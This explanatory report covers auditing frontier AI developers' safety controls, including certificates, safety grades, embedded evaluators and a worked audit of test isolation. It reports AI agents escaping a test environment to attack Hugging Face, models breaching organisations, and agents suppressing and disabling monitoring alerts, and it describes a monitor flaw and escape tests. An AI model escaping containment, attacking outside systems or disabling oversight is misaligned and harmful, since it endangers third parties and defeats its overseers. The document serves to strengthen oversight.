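A developer may offer an auditor certificates it already holds, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for managing AI. A certifier checks that the company has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and has senior managers review the results. A company without these arrangements would probably struggle to keep the promises in its framework.

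But the standard applies to companies of every kind, including a small firm that uses AI to sort job applications. It doesn't specify which abilities make a model too dangerous to release, or how strong the safeguards must be. A certifier could find that a developer has an orderly process for assessing risks even if that process overlooks the worst one, which is much the same mistake Exxon's auditors made at Longford.

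Security certificates come closer to covering an AI developer's basic controls. ISO/IEC 27001 covers how an organisation manages information security. SOC 2 is a report that accountants produce on a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also tests how they operated over a period, often six to 12 months. An auditor checking whether departing staff lose their access can save time by starting with a good Type 2 report.

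However, the company helps decide which systems such a report covers. A report on the service that customers use may omit the computers on which researchers train new models. The standards also give the company considerable freedom to choose its controls, and they usually address intruders, careless staff and dishonest insiders. A company could meet them without testing whether an AI model can escape its test environment. Before relying on a certificate, an auditor should read its scope and ask for a list of every system that holds an unreleased model. Any listed system outside that scope still needs testing.

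## What outside examiners have found at AI developers so far

Outsiders have judged AI developers mostly by what the companies publish. A few have read internal documents, and fewer still have tested a control themselves. Another kind of evidence comes from the incidents of 2026, in which several basic controls failed and the damage reached other organisations.

### Grades from public documents

For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven AI researchers and governance experts graded the safety practices of nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from a survey of the companies and from public material, such as research papers and the reports companies publish with new models. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. The experts graded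 each domain from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
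| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

An auditor can find weaknesses in the design of a company's controls by reading documents, without visiting the company. For example, OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' consent. The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development.

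But the grades also partly reflect how much a company discloses. The five companies that answered the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) have the five highest scores. If answering were unrelated to the scores, the chance of this would be one in 126. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts more to credit and is itself one of the indicators. A company with good controls that it keeps private would get a poor grade.

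A grade can also reflect government regulation rather than the company's own work. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- for safety frameworks, although neither has published one. The Future of Life Institute explained that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

Small changes in grade are hard to interpret. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the seven disagreed.

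Published documents cannot show that staff carry out a control. The experts ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it tests its models for a broad range of dangers. About five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked another company. The ranking may still have been fair, because a company can run excellent tests in a badly isolated environment. The index has an indicator for internal monitoring but no separate indicator for how well tests are isolated.

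### Reviews by people with inside access

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk that the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 would secretly work against people's intentions. The report included material that the public has not seen. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have improved some parts.

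A second review was less favourable. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR later published an updated review that took into account the changes Anthropic planned. It also committed to reviewing the report again if the public version differed in ways that affected METR's opinion.

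In both cases METR judged an argument. A reviewer can spot a gap in an argument by reading it, but she has to trust the company on any fact she can't check. A company could mislead her by choosing which facts to provide.

One METR project came closer to a performance audit. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. An accurate description of those systems in a published framework would not have revealed these weaknesses. But three weeks of testing by one person on part of a system can't show how often the monitoring fails in ordinary use.

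### The controls that failed in 2026

The most serious known incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment that should have been cut off from the internet. Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part, and that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

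OpenAI's monitoring also failed. According to its technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, four days after the disclosure. Nobody at OpenAI acted on the evidence in time to stop the attack. A lack of records was probably not the main weakness, since the messages survived for METR to examine.

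Anthropic had a similar, smaller problem. Its models broke into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests dated back to April, but Anthropic did not disclose the breaches until 30 July.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to the outlet's report that misconfigurations by Irregular, an AI testing firm, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If several developers use the same contractor and none checks its work, the same mistake can affect them all. An auditor would want to see how each developer tested the contractor's set-up before putting a powerful model into it.

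According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, OpenAI and other developers also often disclosed escapes publicly only weeks or months afterwards, sometimes after independent researchers had already discovered them. They may have told the authorities or the victims sooner. On 16 September OpenAI published a new framework for disclosing such incidents, and said it would lean towards openness even when unsure whether an incident mattered.

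Calling the problem a "misconfiguration", like saying that Boeing's bolts were missing, doesn't explain why someone set up the environment wrongly or why nobody noticed before the test began. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as evidence of what capable agents can do without proper safeguards. The company promised better-isolated test environments, stronger controls on agents and more resources for intervening quickly. These repairs are sensible, but they don't explain why the earlier safeguards were inadequate.

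The outside investigation also had limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit initially spent two days at OpenAI, and return visits brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones (whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright). If all three had read messages for ten hours a day, they would have had about nine seconds per message. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. The investigation is good evidence that hundreds of agents took part, but its account of why they took part deserves more caution.

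### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection and public-nuisance laws. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames a company culture that puts growth and fast development before safety. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested these allegations.

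OpenAI and California agree that agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, but they disagree about the cause. A company spokesman told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI developer has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The incidents at Anthropic and Meta partly support this claim. But a problem can be common because several companies neglect the same control, so his reply does not refute the negligence allegation.

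According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, the state alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that agents reached foreign government databases containing health information and gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. To calculate a failure rate, an auditor would need to know how many tests OpenAI ran, and the rate would still leave out escapes that nobody noticed. Eighty escapes in 1,000 tests would suggest that the isolation barely worked, while 80 in ten million would suggest that it rarely failed, although one of those failures still did serious damage.

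The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If so, a lack of alerts is poor evidence that nothing went wrong, and an auditor would need records that the agents could not change.

The two sides also dispute how much OpenAI has revealed. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the affected organisations. Both accounts could be true, because a company can publish a lot and still withhold what an investigator asks for.

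Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, pay penalties and give up any profits from the practices he challenges. The case could also reveal internal records, since a court can compel a company to produce documents that an invited evaluator can only request.

### The terms for embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to have independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise for his company. The agreements that followed differ widely.

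Anthropic began with the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that the deal is not exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

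Anthropic pays Accenture directly, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic says the money should, in the long run, come from a pool or from governments. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators who have no other significant business with the developers and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so judging its independence would require knowing how much of that work involves Anthropic.

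METR's agreement with Anthropic, which Anthropic announced in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), gives METR much more freedom. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies.

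Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier.

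OpenAI announced its programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations. Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to let METR test its monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

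Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe some of the terms of each pilot, which are stricter than METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models subvert controls | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
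| Period | Began in October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Evaluators | Six people | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Contact with company staff | Staff encouraged to share information | Staff whom OpenAI authorises | Researchers whom OpenAI approves in advance |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
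| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports | Results on released models only |

All three can tell the public when redactions have affected their work. If they couldn't, readers would not know whether an evaluator had found nothing or had been unable to publish her findings.

Under its unusual interview rules, Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. If it finds no record and OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a sound basis, since auditors also look for support for testimony, but here the company under examination decides whether to provide some of that support.

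The limit on Transluce could matter more, because it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. According to California's attorney general, the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models. If Transluce found a serious problem in such an internal model, its full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public would not see the result.

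The nonprofits have some protection from financial pressure. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR pays for its own work at Anthropic. METR's *Featured Research* says it takes no compensation for risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. METR's money comes from individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

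Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, and even an unpaid evaluator may want to be invited back. Anthropic compares its arrangement with that of bank examiners, who work inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator, so the bank cannot dismiss them.

### What the critics say

Critics of OpenAI's programme mainly object that it gives evaluators less access than Altman promised. In September he said they would have "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that.

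In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to report a manager's mistake might well stay quiet.

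OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, its lead on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and a pilot is a reasonable way to learn how to protect them. But the lack of standards cannot explain all the restrictions, since Anthropic had given METR broader access a month earlier.

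Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and thought their work valuable, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which he found plausible. He was more doubtful about Goodfire, whose task looked to him like contract work. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings.

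Another limitation is that these evaluators will mostly study how models behave and whether monitoring catches misbehavior. The published plans for OpenAI contain little about the other controls that failed in 2026, such as checks on contractors and prompt reporting of incidents. METR's agreement with Anthropic leaves more room to examine such controls, because METR can publish findings on incidents and company practices.

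Few results are public so far. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's development of new models. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. That question is important, but answering it doesn't show whether Anthropic's basic controls work. Transluce's six weeks won't end until about mid-January 2027.

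### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who will speak to them, and a dispute in October may have made employees less willing to do so. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

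Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. The researchers believe OpenAI used the rules on information as a pretext for dismissing them over their work on safety.

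OpenAI denies this. It said in a statement that an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI has not publicly specified what they did.

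Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence who is right. OpenAI may have reasons, such as confidentiality, for keeping the details private, but without them outsiders can't check its account. The researchers know what they shared, but they may not know everything OpenAI considered. Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI did not do so, although it acknowledged that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

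Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, because those employees do not know which conversation broke company policy. An auditor could ask to read the investigation file in confidence and check whether the policy existed in writing before the conversations. She could also look at how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rule but had no dealings with METR.

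## How a basic safety audit of an AI developer would work

Suppose an AI developer ran 100,000 tests of models' hacking ability last year. In each test, staff gave a model a practice target, such as a copy of a website with a known flaw, and recorded whether it broke in. The developer requires every test to run in an isolated, monitored environment, and an outside auditor wants to know whether this control worked.

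### Criteria and population

The developer's safety framework may promise only "isolated, monitored environments", which two people could interpret very differently. The White House accord is not much more exact. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a White House statement on the signatories' next steps. They agreed to announce by the end of 2026 a timetable for technical controls to ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways", and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

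Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, describe how to make a vague promise testable. The company, or a firm it hires, works out what must be true for the promise to hold and then writes specific controls to make it true. Here, the auditor and the developer might settle on five criteria:

1. Before each run, an automatic check confirms that the environment has no open route to the internet or to the company's other systems.
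2. Models in different runs cannot communicate with one another.
3. A monitor records every command and connection in a place the model cannot alter.
4. A serious alert reaches someone with the authority to stop the run, who responds within 15 minutes.
5. Contractors follow the same rules.

Each criterion addresses a failure from 2026, such as the messages between OpenAI's supposedly separate agents. The auditor should commit to the 15-minute limit before seeing any response times.

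She then lists the runs, counting each attempt by one model at one practice target as a run. She works from contractors' invoices and the records of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to the company's computers, because the evaluation team's own list might omit a test that a researcher ran informally. She includes training exercises in which a model practises hacking, because an escape during training is just as dangerous as one during a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-behaved system and misses a riskier one, such as an internal research model.

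Contractors carried out 2,000 of the 100,000 runs. A random sample of 59 runs would include none of theirs about 30% of the time, so if she samples, she should sample theirs separately.

### Testing the design

To test the design, the auditor follows one run from the researcher's request to the final result and looks for ways the model could get out of its environment. For example, the environment may have no direct internet connection, but the model may need to download software from a company server that does. She checks what that server will accept from the model, and whether anyone has left passwords where the model can get them.

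She examines the monitor in the same way. METR's tester attacked Anthropic's monitoring and found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify internal agents' activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. At the hypothetical developer, the monitor recognises a hacking test by a label in the environment's settings. This can work only if everyone applies the label, so the auditor makes a note to check whether they do.

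She also asks how long the company keeps its records. If it deletes network logs after 30 days, she can test only the last month of the year. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample audit finding that a company had deleted key data before anyone investigated an incident.

### Testing every run

The auditor could now pick runs at random and check each one's settings and logs by hand, which might take 20 minutes per run. If every sampled run was properly isolated and monitored, the sample-size formula gives the following results at 95% confidence.

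| Clean runs in the sample | Deviation rate is below | Uncontained runs there could still be among 100,000 | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | Almost 5,000 | 20 |
| 299 | 1% | Almost 1,000 | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | Almost 100 | 1,000 |

A 5% limit could leave thousands of uncontained runs, and a model might need only one to attack another company. To have a 95% chance of finding a single uncontained run among 100,000, the auditor would have to check 95,000 of them, which would take more than 15 years of full-time work.

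A computer can check all 100,000 runs overnight. The auditor writes a program that compares the scheduler's list with the monitor's records, and each environment's network settings with the approved ones. She downloads the network records herself instead of accepting a copy from the team under audit, and she gets them from equipment outside the test environment, where the model could not have altered them. To check the program, she samples 59 of the runs it passed and examines them by hand.

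### Trying to get out

A barrier can fail even when its settings are correct. Checking the settings could have revealed the misconfigurations at Anthropic and Meta. But OpenAI's agents, according to Charnock and colleagues, exploited a vulnerability in their test environment, so the settings might have looked correct.

The auditor asks security specialists to try to escape from the environment in which the model runs. From inside it, they try to reach a computer on the internet that the auditor controls, send a message to another run, and delete a line from the log. They do this on a Sunday night without warning the staff on duty, and time how long it takes someone to stop the run. A few senior people know beforehand, so that nobody treats the test as a real attack. The specialists could also let a model try, since it may find a route they would miss, but they would need a second barrier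 around the first.

If nobody gets out, the test has shown that the barrier held for a few days against these people, and perhaps this model. A more capable model might still get out, so the company should repeat the test whenever it has a more capable model.

### A shortfall and its cause

Suppose the program finds 620 runs with no monitoring records. The company's researchers carried out 575 of them, and a contractor carried out the other 45. The contractor's environment also had an open connection to the internet. The auditor tells the company about the connection the same day, because a model could use it before she finishes her report.

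A random sample of 59 from all 100,000 runs would have included none of the 620 about 69% of the time. Even a sample of 2,995 would have included none of the 45 runs with the open connection about a quarter of the time.

The auditor still has to explain why all 620 runs lacked the label that the monitor looks for. Staff build test environments from templates, and the runs came from two of the 15 templates in use. The company's security team had reviewed 12 templates, and all 12 had the label. The other three came from researchers and contractors, whose templates did not need a review, and two of those lacked the label.

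If reviews made no difference, the chance that both faulty templates would be among the three unreviewed ones is 3 in 105, or about 3%. This is better evidence than a manager's opinion, although researchers and contractors might have made more mistakes than the central team for some other reason.

| Part of the finding | What the auditor reports |
|---|---|
| Criteria | Every hacking test must run in an isolated environment with a working monitor |
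| Condition | 620 of 100,000 runs had no working monitor, and 45 of those also had an open internet connection |
| Cause | Researchers and contractors could use templates that the security team had not reviewed |
| Effect | A model could have attacked outside computers without anyone at the company noticing |

The network records show that models used the open connection in two runs, both times to download software. The company may reply that no harm occurred. The auditor can print that reply, but it doesn't change the finding, because the company was relying on luck.

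She could recommend that the scheduler block every hacking test until the monitor confirms that it is receiving records, no matter who built the template. This would be better than recommending that the company "strengthen its review of templates", which the company could close by sending a memo. Charnock and colleagues recommend making a senior employee formally accountable for the response to an assessment and taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board.

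Two months later, the auditor returns and asks a researcher to start a run without the label. If the run starts, the recommendation stays open. She also runs her program on the records from those two months, and repeats the check a year later in case the fix has lapsed.

### Other basic processes

The same steps work for other controls, with different lists and tests.

| Process | What the auditor lists | What she checks | Direct test |
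|---|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Every person and program able to read them | Whether someone approved each account, and whether leavers still have one | Try to copy a dummy file of weights off the network |
| Pre-release assessment | Every model released, including to staff | Whether the promised tests came before the release | Repeat some of the tests |
| Incident reporting | Every serious alarm, with related staff messages | Whether someone reported each incident on time | Stage a harmless incident |
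| Staff reporting channels | Every concern that staff raised | Who replied, when, and what happened to the employee | Submit a test concern |
| Supplier oversight | Every contractor paid to work with a model | Whether the company inspected the set-up before work began | Try to get out of the contractor's environment |

A developer releases so few major models that an auditor can check every assessment. Gomez and colleagues suggest verifying cryptographically that the model the company tested is the one it released. They also suggest looking for occasions when the safety framework stopped or changed a decision. If there are none, the models may all have been safe enough, or the people who approve releases may be ignoring the assessments. Minutes of their meetings could help the auditor tell which explanation is right.

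When checking incident reporting, an auditor should use the company's own definition of an incident as well as the legal one, if the company's is broader, because the legal definition can leave out serious incidents. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting, because California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident covers dangerous model behaviour only outside an evaluation. An auditor who checked only whether the company met the legal deadline would have had no finding about the most serious known incident of the year.

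An empty file of staff concerns is hard to interpret. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves because they fear retaliation, think nothing will change or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. An auditor could use an anonymous survey to find out whether staff know about the reporting channel and would dare to use it.

### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far they can rely on an audit. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

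| Level | What the auditor does | What she takes on trust | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system from outside for a few weeks or months, and reads some internal documents | Most of what the company tells her | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months on internal records, interviews and partial access to models' inner workings | That the areas she samples are representative, and that the company is not actively deceiving her | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
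| AAL-3, high | Monitors the company for years, with full access to models and the right to examine anything | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Adds tamper-evident records, checks of the hardware and surprise inspections by several teams | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks, or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

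The dates for the two highest levels assume that large investments begin soon. The paper recommends that every frontier developer start with at least AAL-1, and that the leading ones aim to reach AAL-2 soon.

The hypothetical audit is closest to AAL-2. The auditor uses internal records and has specialists test the barrier, but she would not find a second set of computers that the company had left off the scheduler. At AAL-3 she probably would, because auditors at that level account for the company's computing power and look for large undisclosed training runs.

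The levels combine how certain the auditor is with how much of the company she has examined. An auditor who checks every run of the hacking tests can be very confident about whether they were isolated but know nothing about who can read the weights. She should therefore state her certainty and the scope of her examination separately.

### Compliance reviews and internal audit

Homewood and colleagues consider who could check whether a company follows its safety framework. They rate the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) highly for experience of compliance reviews but low for AI expertise, and give AI evaluation organisations such as METR the opposite ratings. A joint team could therefore be better than either alone, although it would cost more to set up and might make it unclear who is responsible for the result.

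The paper also offers companies three versions of a review. In the "minimalist" version, an accounting firm reads material such as organisation charts and board minutes, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the "comprehensive" version, accountants and specialists also interview staff and examine technical systems. The company then publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

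A minimalist review would have found none of the 620 unmonitored runs, because an organisation chart doesn't show which templates lack a label. The company could still announce the review. A comprehensive review might have found them, depending on which controls the reviewers tested, because under the paper's proposal they would test a random set for each objective. Random selection stops a company from preparing only the controls it expects reviewers to pick, but the auditor should always include key controls such as isolation.

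Gomez and colleagues argue for an internal audit function. They favour a chief audit executive who works for the company, reports to its board and can bring in outside specialists. Internal auditors already work within the company's security arrangements, so they can examine sensitive records with less risk of a leak. They could also run the auditor's program every night and find an unmonitored run the next morning instead of months later.

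The paper acknowledges that outsiders may doubt a company that checks its own work, and that automated audit tools need auditing themselves. An external auditor could help with both problems by secretly starting a harmless run without the label and seeing whether the internal team reports it. If the team reports it the next day, outsiders have some reason to trust the year's other 364 nightly checks.

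### Objections to using the method on AI developers

A company can pass a compliance audit even if its promises are too weak. Homewood and colleagues accept this, and distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risks. For example, a developer could isolate every hacking test perfectly and then release a model that helps amateurs attack hospitals. Still, the controls that failed in 2026 included some that the companies meant to have, and a compliance audit can find such failures. The escape attempt also tests adequacy, because a barrier that specialists can defeat is inadequate even if it meets the framework's requirements. The auditor has no equally direct test of whether a model is safe to release.

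Audits may also be too slow. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, by Krywko, observes that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Gomez and colleagues put major releases about 110 days apart, so a yearly report could be three models out of date. But they expect findings about access controls, logging and monitoring to last longer than findings about models, because companies change those systems less often. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. In the example, the auditor would name the templates she tested, and if a researcher later altered one, her conclusion would not cover it until someone repeated the tests. A new model should also count as a change, because it may get past a barrier that contained the previous one.

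There are also few developers to audit and few people qualified to audit them. HHS OIG could sample from thousands of nursing homes, but no auditor can draw useful averages from a handful of AI companies. The small number of companies matters less when auditing a single control, because each company has thousands of runs, accounts and alarms to check. The shortage of auditors is also less severe for checking basic controls than for assessing dangerous abilities. Gomez and colleagues point out that ordinary IT and security audit skills transfer well to such systems, and *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests training academic researchers to help.

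Having few clients can also compromise an auditor's independence, and this problem is harder to solve. In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees may count as a threat to independence. If a firm audited only nine AI developers and each paid the same, each would provide about 11% of its fees. The firm would need clients in other industries or, as in Gujarat, payment from a central pool.

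Companies worry that auditors will leak their secrets, and outsiders do cause security breaches. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020, though third parties include far more than auditors. An auditor checking isolation needs to see settings and logs, but not the model's weights or design. She can read the settings and logs on a company computer in a locked room, much as European Central Bank inspectors do at banks. OpenAI already gives its embedded assessors access to source code and monitoring systems where their work requires it, according to ITPro.

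An auditor can sometimes make up for less access to a model with more data or computing power. Goyal and colleagues trained detection programs to carry out three audit tasks, and varied how much of the model's inner workings, how much data and how much computing power each program had. Data and computing power mattered more than access for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had substituted a false response for the model's real one. Both results come from small models that the researchers built, so they may not hold for the largest models. Still, the results suggest that auditors should be most reluctant to give up access when they have reason to doubt the company's honesty.

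Checklists can replace judgement, especially once companies know what is on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recognises this risk and recommends that auditors be free to choose their methods and follow up on what they find. METR's tester found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring by attacking the system, and no general checklist would have mentioned that setting. But a clever tester might spend three weeks on the monitor and never ask whether contractors use it. The auditor can divide her time, spending perhaps two thirds on the five criteria and the rest on whatever looks suspicious.

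Finally, one could argue that public regulators should do this work, because a company can't dismiss them and they can order repairs. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) also describes a paper she co-wrote, which warns of capture, where an industry gains influence over its overseers, and of "regulatory moats", rules that shield established companies from competitors. Audit costs could create such a moat, but a $1 million audit would be at most 0.2% of revenue for any company large enough to fall under the Illinois law.

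Regulators also have weaknesses. The FAA was responsible for overseeing Boeing's factory when a plane left it without the bolts that secure the door plug, and governments struggle to match what AI companies pay. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that private auditors do the testing, overseen by a nonprofit body modelled on the PCAOB. This body could pay more than a government agency and revoke the accreditation of auditors who did poor work. The government would approve its standards.

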